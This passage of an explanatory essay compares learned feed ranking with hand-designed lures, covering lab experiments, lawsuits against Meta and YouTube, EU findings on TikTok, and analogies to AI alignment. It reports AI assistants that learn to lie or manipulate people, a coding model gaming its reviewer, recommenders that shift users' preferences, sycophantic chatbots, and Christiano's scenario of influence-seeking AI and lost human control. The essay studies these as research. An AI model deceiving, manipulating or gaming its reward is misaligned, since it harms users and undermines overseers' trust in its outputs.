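Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. Their experiment can't separate that preference from the effect of the hidden rewards, because about three quarters of the rewards players found were on the target side. A program that only tracked its own winnings might also have chosen the target more often. Still, the result fits poorly with the slot-machine account of feeds, since a predictable pattern did as well as any other method tried on the task. However, choosing between two options is different from deciding whether to keep scrolling.

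### Misleading advice from an AI

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned model of people with a theoretical one in the same game. In the game, 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds, and after that it chose when to lie.

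With 12 of the teams, the assistant planned its lies using a formula for trust adapted from earlier research. With the other 13, it used a neural network that had learned from data how students distribute their points. The neural network version significantly reduced the teams' scores. The formula version also seemed to reduce them, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The neural network version reduced scores significantly more than the formula version.

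This is some evidence that data can reveal weaknesses that a simple theory misses. But the two versions also planned different distances ahead and used different reward formulas, so the source of the trust model may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also designed part of the deception by hand, with the assistant always lying by backing the wrong answer of the team's most accurate member.

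The students came to trust the assistant less, but only after it had done much of the damage. They had the advantage of learning the right answer after every round. The assistant depended on the same information to keep track of the team, so Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would mostly fail in real situations, where such feedback is rare.

Language models can manipulate people without first learning from a particular game. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some agents were neutral, some had a manipulative goal, and some had that goal plus a set of established psychological strategies.

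| Agent | Shifted toward harmful options, financial | Shifted toward harmful options, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative goal plus strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The strategies made no noticeable difference. Psychological knowledge may still have mattered, but nobody had to supply it separately, because language models train on a great deal of human writing about persuasion. The trial started from a manipulative goal, unlike the experiments in which training on approval made chatbots manipulative.

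### Images evolved for single neurons

The bandit adversary had only four possible moves on each trial, because it could reward either square, both or neither. A search over pictures has far more options to try, and so more chance of finding something that nobody would have thought of. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran such a search using neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a brain area that responds to complex shapes such as faces.

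Each search began with 40 meaningless gray textures. Each image had a code that an image-generating network could turn into a picture. A monkey looked at a screen while each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and electrodes recorded how strongly a neuron, or a small group of them, fired. An algorithm kept the ten images that produced the strongest firing and made 30 new ones by combining and altering the codes of images that had scored well. The cycle ran for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

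Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these searches in six monkeys, and firing in response to the synthetic images rose in nearly all of the searches. They compared each site's strongest response to a synthetic image with its strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

Among 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and torsos. The images evolved for it showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots, which looks vaguely like a monkey but is unlikely to be something an experimenter would have drawn. At another site, the best natural images drew a slightly stronger response than the evolved ones. They showed a person who looked after the animals, wearing a protective mask and gown.

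The evolved images resemble supernormal stimuli, but an algorithm made the variations that Tinbergen and Perdeck had made by hand. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) write in *XDream* that researchers had traditionally found effective images through intuition, earlier studies and luck. Intuition is a poor guide because a neuron's preferences may not match any category that people use. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

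These experiments are good evidence that blind search can find stimuli people wouldn't design, but weak evidence about motives, because a neuron's strong response to an image doesn't show that the monkey likes the image or would choose to keep looking at it. An experimenter could test that by selecting images for how long the monkey looks at them, which would also be closer to how a short-video feed selects videos.

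### From short games to longer use

The bandit and trust games lasted minutes and paid little. A bandit player received 40 cents for taking part and typically won about 25 cents more, so few people had much reason to work out what the program was doing. People might resist better with more at stake. But a platform can observe someone for years, while the bandit adversary had only 100 choices to work with.

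A longer search would also need a better stand-in. The adversary trains on whole simulated games, so the stand-in has to behave like a person from start to finish, which is harder than predicting the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. The model predicts people's next choices reasonably well, because people often repeat themselves, but it doesn't behave like them when it plays by itself. An adversary trained against this model would learn nothing about steering people with rewards, because rewards don't affect the model's choices.

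Even a good stand-in can predict badly once an adversary exploits it. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the adversary may push the game into situations that never came up in normal play, where the stand-in has no data. They suggest testing the adversary on people, retraining the stand-in on their responses, and repeating this until it works. Their own adversaries went through only one round, while a feed's ranking model goes through many.

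## Learned search compared with lures designed by hand

In the laboratory games, experimenters chose a target and a program found a way to reach it. Platforms divide the work similarly, but their designers also build lures themselves. The table compares learned search with a designer who relies only on experience and intuition. Few designers do, since most companies test what they build.

| | Hand-designed lure | Learned search |
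|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | An idea of what attracts people | A record of responses and a number to maximize |
| Number of trials | A few versions | Billions of posts shown each day |
| Speed of feedback | Usually days or weeks | Minutes to a day |
| Fit to the individual | Usually the same for everyone | A separate choice for each person and moment |
| Range of options | Whatever the designer can imagine and build | Whatever is in the pool of posts or messages |
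| Intent and understanding | The designer expects it to attract people and has some idea why | Engineers want the metric to rise but may not know what raises it |
| Correction | Change or remove the feature | Change the metric, rules or data, then test the result |

Learned search and hand design can each find lures that the other would miss. A ranking model may detect that one accountant watches pressure-washing videos at 1 a.m., which no designer would have guessed. But a model that only orders posts could not have produced the like button.

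Designers may also understand less than the table suggests. Loren Brichter tuned pull-to-refresh by feel and never meant it to be addictive. Designers still have an advantage over learned search, because the gesture is in a known place in the software and anyone who dislikes its effects knows what to remove.

### Trials per day

Suppose a platform has 500 million daily users who each see 100 posts a day. If each post shown to a user counts as one trial, the platform runs 50 billion trials a day. A designer who tests one new version at a time, for two weeks each, finishes one test in the time the platform runs 700 billion trials.

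That ratio is misleading because one view provides much less information than a finished test. Suppose 10% of views lead to a like, and the company wants to detect an increase to 10.05%. A common rule of thumb for the size of such a test is:

views per version = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 0.10 and the difference d is 0.0005, each version needs about 5.8 million views, so comparing two takes about 11.5 million. Fifty billion views a day are enough for about 4,300 such comparisons, which is about 60,000 times the designer's rate.

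Even this is only a rough guide. One person's 100 views are not independent, and most are of posts the system already predicted would succeed, so the system learns less from them. But training uses each view to adjust many of the model's parameters, while a simple test uses it to answer one question.

The system has far less data on any one person, about whom it records 36,500 views in a year at this rate. It can learn someone's tastes quickly because it has already learned from millions of others which tastes go together. Designers also generalize from people they have known or studied, but they have far fewer people to draw on.

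### Which parts people designed

The parts of a feed fall roughly into two groups, with some mixed cases.

| Part of the feed | Main origin | What the other method adds |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll, autoplay, pull-to-refresh | Design | Live tests can decide whether a feature stays |
| Like button and public counts | Design | Instagram tested hiding the counts |
| Metric and weights | Design | Kuaishou has a model set some weights |
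| Wording of notifications | Mostly design | Duolingo's algorithm picks from messages that staff wrote |
| Timing of optional notifications | Search | People set limits and penalties |
| Order of posts | Search | People write rules that filter and adjust it |
| Creators' style | Mostly search, by creators and ranking together | Creators also follow their own ideas and tastes |

Real feeds therefore combine hand design with learned search. People build the screen, gestures, buttons and counters, and choose the measure of success. The search then fills the feed with whatever scores well on that measure.

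Experiments show that changing either the channel or the search alone can change behavior. Turning off autoplay reduced viewing on Netflix with the same catalog, and changing only the recommendations increased viewing in the WatchLens study. The measure that the search optimizes also matters. A Polish party said its posts became mostly negative after Facebook changed its measure in 2018, although nobody at Facebook had asked for negative posts.

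The channel also determines what the search can learn. The like button rewards authors and gives the ranking model something to predict. A designer who adds a button may therefore give the search a new target without knowing which posts it will favor.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have had a legal reason to separate design from search, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. People who sue over a feed therefore try to show that the platform's design harmed them, rather than the posts it displayed.

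On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She said the design of their platforms had caused her to use them compulsively from the age of six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations among the features she blamed. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

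Her list includes both designed and learned parts, but the jury had to treat them differently. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the instruction that a company was not liable for "recommending any third-party content" and could be liable only for a feature or activity that was part of its platform's "design or operation". Roughly, jurors could hold a company liable for autoplay starting another video, but not for the ranking model's choice of video.

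The verdict doesn't show which features persuaded the jurors, because Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) covers whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram as a whole and has no separate questions about scrolling, notifications or recommendations.

Meta tried to stop the case before trial by arguing that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to watch content. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl replied that a feature could cause harm even if the posts it kept K.G.M. watching were harmful too. Kuhl left the question of causation to the jury, citing an expert's opinion and K.G.M.'s testimony that infinite scroll and autoplay had harmed her. A user's testimony is weak evidence of causation, because nobody can observe how the same childhood would have gone with a feed that ended.

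On June 9, 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared."

### Whether design can be separated from content

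Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* (2026) that the line between a feed's design and decisions about its content "seems illusory", because a feed consists of other people's posts and its features are ways of presenting them. Mike Masnick makes the same point in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He argues that if every post on Instagram showed paint drying, the same scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications would addict nobody.

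Masnick's example shows that infinite scroll needs something worth watching, but not that it adds nothing when there is. Suppose a person spends these numbers of minutes on four versions of a feed:

| | Pages that end | Infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
| Dull posts | 5 | 6 |
| Posts selected for the user | 30 | 60 |

Infinite scroll adds 30 minutes to a session when the posts are well chosen but only one minute when they are dull. Removing the scroll from the 60-minute feed shortens the session by 30 minutes, and replacing the selected posts with dull ones instead shortens it by 54. These reductions add up to 84 minutes, more than the whole session, so the 60 minutes can't be divided between the two causes.

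Goldman is therefore right that the effects don't separate cleanly. But this doesn't excuse the designer, because infinite scroll still doubles the time in the example, and a harm can have two causes that each make a substantial difference. Kuhl's phrase "regardless of the content" is plausible if it means that no particular post was responsible, but wrong if it means that the features would have had the same effect with any posts.

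Another California judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the related federal cases, let claims about weak parental controls proceed in November 2023. But The Verge Today's *Meta google tiktok snap social media addiction lawsuits* (2023) reports that she found Section 230 protected endless feeds and "addictive" algorithms. She thus treated endless scrolling as publishing, whereas the other court had treated it as the company's own design. In briefs to an appeals court, Meta (2025) defended her view that claims about some of its features treated it as a publisher, while state attorneys general (2025) argued that she had wrongly dismissed part of their case.

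### The later cases

Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). That month a second plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta without payment. He had already settled with Google, TikTok and Snap.

Meta said the plaintiff, R.K.C., had averaged only 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), the lawyer Jessica Nall says that such light use makes it hard to blame infinite scroll. The plaintiff would have to point to harmful content instead, which strengthens the Section 230 defense. Lawsuits over design are therefore better suited to harm from spending too long on an app than to harm from what a ranking model shows people,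 though even a few minutes of the wrong videos could do harm.

The next trial was to combine the cases of two teenagers. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks beforehand, Meta settled in late October, and Snap settled on November 2, just before opening statements. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential, so the settlements don't show which features were to blame. K.G.M.'s is still the only one of the Los Angeles cases that a jury has decided. Two more trials are set for 2027 (Daily Journal, *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*).

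Most of the public terms of the largest settlement concern the channel. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts. Regulators can write and check such rules without knowing what a ranking model has learned. A time cap also limits how long a child can spend on the feed, whatever the model selects.

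California has tried to restrict learned search directly, with a law that limits personalized feeds for minors. Meta sued to block those limits, arguing that they violate the First Amendment (Meta, 2025).

### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so regulators don't have to separate design from content. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) treats infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as parts of one addictive design.

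The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users. It says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Those signs can count as success in a system that ranks for engagement, since it is designed to produce long sessions and frequent visits. The company could use the same records to spot a problem, but only if someone decides to treat them as a warning.

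The Commission suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. An inspector could check the first two by using the app. The third leaves open what the recommender should stop selecting and how anyone would know that it had stopped.

*EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that TikTok strongly rejects the EU's preliminary findings and could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The findings did not decide the case.

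### Whether learned search exploits people more effectively

The best reason to think learned search can outperform lures designed by hand is personalization. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of post, each irresistible to a different 0.1% of users. A designer who picks one kind and shows it to everyone will hold the attention of 0.1% of users. A search that learns which kind works on each user could eventually hold the attention of all of them, without a theory of why any kind works.

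There is little direct evidence from people on whether learned search works better than lures designed by hand. In the two-option game, a trained adversary and the best program based on intuition did about equally well. Platform experiments don't settle the question either. Turning off autoplay on Netflix reduced use by far more than a typical improvement to a learned recommender increases it, but such improvements are made to systems that are already good. Removing ranking substantially reduced time spent on Facebook and Instagram.

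Learned search is also limited to what the platform logs, while a human manipulator may not be. A confidence trickster can hear hesitation in a victim's voice or learn that she has just been widowed, and can use either immediately. A feed might detect signs of her grief in what she watches, but it will have no record of her telling a neighbor that she is lonely.

An ordinary feed can also show only posts that already exist, and it may fail to find the best of them. The campaign urging people to sleep seems to have revealed a demand for celebrity videos that the recommender had missed. The limit to existing posts is weakening as creators adapt to rankings and language models write posts on request.

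Finally, a system that annoys people may lose them. This limit protects users only if their annoyance affects the metric in time, and Twitter's 33-day notification test was probably too short for that. It doesn't protect people who dislike a feed but keep returning.

Learned search is probably better than a designer at finding what will hold a particular person's attention. It isn't necessarily better at exploiting people, because much of what holds their attention is what they want. To compare learned search with hand-designed lures, researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with or without infinite scroll and with or without personalized ranking, as in the four-feed example. They would need to measure time spent and ask people afterward whether they were glad they had spent it.

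### Exploitation without intent

Suppose a ranking model shows betting videos to someone who is trying to quit gambling. Nobody at the company chose those videos for him, and the model has no concept of quitting. This can count as exploitation only if exploitation does not require intent.

One view is that exploitation, in the ordinary moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of people, which requires someone who knows about the advantage. On this view, the company may have been careless, and the man may have suffered just as much, but to call it exploitation is to accuse someone of a decision that nobody made.

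The other answer is that exploitation describes how a lure works, regardless of intent. The fluorescent lures of *Olindias formosus* exploit young rockfish, although the animal has no plan. Intent is also weak evidence of exploitation. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, points out that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people reading and watching. Few readers feel exploited by cliffhangers, even though writers use them on purpose.

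One objection to the second answer is that it covers too much, since a road that attracts egg-laying insects with polarized light would also be exploiting them. But the jellyfish has its lures because they brought its ancestors food, whereas attracting insects plays no part in why the road is there. A feed is like the jellyfish. The betting videos appear because similar videos held similar viewers, and the company earns money from the extra viewing. This is a good reason to call the effect exploitation if the man gets nothing he wanted from it, even before anyone at the company finds out.

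Blame is a separate matter and depends largely on what people knew. The question on the Los Angeles Superior Court form was whether Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, not whether Meta meant to harm them. The punitive damages required more, because California law allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud.

A company's knowledge can also change while its software stays the same. Facebook may not have intended its ranking to favor posts that users considered "bad for the world". But after its own test showed that a model could demote them, the company was deciding how many to leave near the top of the feed.

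## How the example of feeds is used in arguments about AI

Some writers compare a future AI system to a feed, because both could find people's weaknesses by trying things and collecting data on the results. Others compare the AI to the people who use the feed, because it too may have learned proxies that something else can exploit.

### The analogy between drives and trained proxies

The comparison with users has four premises:

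1. Natural selection gave people drives, such as the wish for approval, that tracked useful things in the conditions where they evolved.
2. Feeds select posts by how strongly people respond, and some of those posts satisfy a drive without delivering what it tracked.
3. Training gives an AI system proxies too, which track what its developers want on the training examples.
4. A search for inputs that satisfy those proxies will find some that don't deliver what the developers wanted.

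Suppose a company trains a model to approve computer code that works. In the training examples, tidy code usually works, so the model may learn to approve tidy code. If the company then rewards a second model for writing code that gets approved, the second model may learn to write tidy code that fails.

A proxy can also fail because conditions change by accident, as when aquatic insects lay their eggs on shiny roads. Nobody built the roads to attract insects, so the damage depends on where the roads are. A search makes failure much more likely. If the reviewing model wrongly approves one faulty program in 10,000, ordinary programmers will rarely benefit from the flaw. A coding model that submits 50,000 different faulty programs has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved, and training will then make it write more programs like that one.

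A search can also get around repairs. Insects stop laying eggs on a road after a town resurfaces it, but if developers fix one flaw in the reviewing model, the coding model can find another.

### Christiano on getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) compares AI to something more like the feed. It argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, or build a model of Bob and use it to search for messages likely to work. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the answer is right.

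Christiano expects companies to profit increasingly by manipulating customers, and police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. He expects that people will notice such problems and improve the measures for a while, but that the corrections will eventually become too complex for human reasoning. People will then leave the corrections to trial and error as well, and gradually lose control of where society is going.

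The essay doesn't discuss feeds, but they fit its early stage well. Facebook gave weight to comments and emoji reactions, and its ranking favored posts that made people angry. X gave weight to replies, which led to ragebait. In both cases, people worked out what had gone wrong and changed the formula. These cases support Christiano's claims that proxies stop tracking the intended goal when they are optimized, and that people can repair them for a while. They are not evidence that the repairs will stop working, which is the step that leads to catastrophe. Ranking by what users say they want would not avoid the problem entirely, since Christiano counts reported life satisfaction among the things that are easy to measure.

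The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence and score well in training because high scores are a good way to gain influence. Christiano expects this only from systems that understand the world in some detail. A model that just predicts clicks doesn't have that understanding, so feeds are not evidence for or against this part of his argument.

### Russell on changing the user

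In a World Economic Forum podcast, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next. The algorithm can do this using only a history of clicks, without any representation of what a person is. Russell thought that hundreds of small nudges a day could change someone a great deal, and that the companies probably hadn't intended this.

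He also said that the companies kept the relevant data to themselves and that the evidence available to outsiders was suggestive but not conclusive. He said he based his claim about what the algorithms had learned on mathematical models. Those models could correctly show that a recommender would gain by changing people, even if no real recommender has learned how to do it.

Whether a recommender would gain from changing a user's preferences depends on how far ahead it is trained to count rewards. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on a car video and a 20% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video. Each conspiracy video the user sees raises the chance of a click on the next one by five percentage points, up to 70%. A ranker trained to maximize the next click will always show car videos and will get an average of nine clicks from 30 videos. Showing only conspiracy videos would get about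 18. The expected totals are equal after five videos, so only a system that counts rewards over more than five videos has an incentive to change the user.

A ranker trained on the next click can still change people by accident. If the conspiracy videos had started at 31%, the ranker would have shown them from the beginning, and the user's taste would have shifted in the same way. But it would never accept fewer clicks now to get more later. Polarization on a platform therefore wouldn't by itself confirm Russell's claim, because divisive posts may also get the most immediate clicks.

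### Simulated recommenders

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training on immediate rewards reliably prevents a system from acting on longer-term incentives. In one test, a program chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. They trained the program only on the current round's reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it did.

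They then trained many programs in parallel, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Programs that happened to cooperate benefited from their earlier choices, so they scored well and were kept, although their own training ignored the future. Even without this selection, programs trained with Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. They tended to repeat their last choice, so their training credited cooperation with rewards that came from an earlier round.

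Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender and found that selection among 20 programs made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. They had built drifting interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase the drift. Rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own past choices, solved the problem in simple tests but not in the news recommender.

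Companies do something similar when they A/B test rankers for weeks and keep the version with the best retention. A version that made its users easier to retain would have an advantage, even if its training objective covered only the next click. The effect is probably much weaker than in the simulation, because companies compare fewer versions and the differences between them are small and noisy.

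In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders trained on immediate engagement with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement. The simulated users' preferences could change, and users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The table shows how much engagement each recommender got, and how much the same items would have been worth under two other sets of preferences.

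| Items judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Long-run with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the immediate one, but what it showed people had no value according to the preferences they started with. The immediate recommender also shifted preferences, though less. Penalizing such shifts largely solved the problem but cut the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. A real platform might lose less, but companies that compete for fractions of a percent would not voluntarily accept a loss close to that size.

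A system can learn to manipulate people even when it gains little from doing so. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a Q-learning recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, drawn from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, a simplified version of an effect researchers have reported on social media.

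The recommender learned to identify a user's politics, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and finally switch to the user's own side. It did not do this to centrists, whom it could not polarize. Repeated training runs produced this manipulative strategy, even though it earned about as much reward as a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. In a real feed, with far more topics and noisier responses, a system might never find a strategy that adds so little reward.

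The researchers in all three studies assumed that recommendations change users and that some of these changes increase the system's reward. If both assumptions are true, Russell is right about the incentive. The simulations can't show how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive.

There is little evidence from real platforms that feeds change people's preferences to make them more predictable. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs. The later experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranking changed some of the users' political views, but it doesn't show that this happened because it made users more predictable. The formula Twitter had published in the year of the experiment scored the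 likely responses to each post. YouTube and Kuaishou have trained recommenders on longer-run rewards, which may create an incentive to change users' preferences, but the gains they reported were in viewing time and return visits.

A platform could test Russell's claim by ranking some users' feeds to maximize the next click and others' to maximize clicks over the long run. After several months, it would show everyone the same random selection of posts. If Russell is right, the long-run group's choices should be easier to predict.

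### The optimists' objections

Optimists point out that developers can correct a model's weaknesses much faster than natural selection can correct people's. Learned feeds have existed for less than one human generation, so selection has had no time to adapt people's drives to them. A developer who finds an input that fools a model can retrain the model and test it again, perhaps within days. Although nobody can directly change a teenager's wish for approval, developers can also change the reward they train a model on.

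*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope's main objection is that developers adjust a model's parameters directly, while natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that does its own learning. By a conservative estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years that selection takes to make one.

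On this view, each person's brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into, so ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, not one system that trained in ancestral conditions and then moved to new ones. The differences between them therefore don't show how a trained model will behave when its inputs change.

Pope is right that someone on TikTok is not like a finished model given unfamiliar inputs, because that person is still learning. But the analogy works if human social drives correspond to the reward used in training. People in Brady and colleagues' experiments learned to post whatever got likes, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because farewells tended to get hearts. In both cases, learning worked normally and the reward was a poor proxy. However, this version of the analogy doesn't support the more worrying claim that a model can behave well throughout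 training and fail afterward.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, contains a reply to this kind of objection. The pessimist keeps returning to evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but a single example can't show which of its features will recur. Language models are now arguably a second example, and researchers can experiment on them directly.

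Some of the optimists still see a risk from AI. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. The writer of that response is much more pessimistic.

Another objection is that feeds have not done most people much harm. Most users keep their jobs, friends and other aims, and Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of ranking on life satisfaction. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes a similar argument about the whole species. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success, measured by reproduction. If intelligence usually worked against reproduction, we should find traces of other intelligent species that died out, such as the ruins of cities built by elephants.

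People have many drives, and hunger, tiredness and the need to earn a living all limit scrolling. This is a fair reply to the claim that one weak proxy must ruin a whole agent. It is less reassuring about AI, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses. A feed has to find out what holds each person's attention, whereas an input that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

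### What retraining can fix

Retraining helps only against weaknesses that someone has found. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day, even if nobody is looking for it.

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it had launched the update without a specific test for sycophancy. Retraining can also replace one weakness with another. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which their chatbot lied about bookings, it learned to talk users out of their trips.

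Developers can also search for weaknesses, and they have some advantages over an attacker. They can examine the model's parameters, run automated attacks on it before release, and repeat the same conversation as often as they like. Dezfouli and colleagues had to simulate people because real players were too slow to train against, but a developer can use the model itself. This helps only if developers search at least as well as anyone who tries later, and act on what they find. Facebook, for example, knew how to demote posts that were "bad for the world" but settled for a weaker version of the demotion.

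### Which premise the evidence supports

The evidence on feeds best supports the premise that a search can exploit people's drives. A ranking system can find posts that people respond to strongly, including some they say they don't want, by measuring responses without any theory of motives. The evidence for this is strongest for political posts on Twitter. Few studies have measured whether such posts also fail to provide what the drives evolved to track, such as lasting friendships, so the evidence on that point is weaker.

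The premise that AI systems learn similar proxies has to be tested on AI systems, because people's responses to feeds can't show what a neural network has learned. Experiments on chatbots trained on approval provide some evidence, though mostly about flaws in the reward. Someone could accept all the findings about feeds and still reasonably doubt that trained models have hidden weaknesses of this kind.
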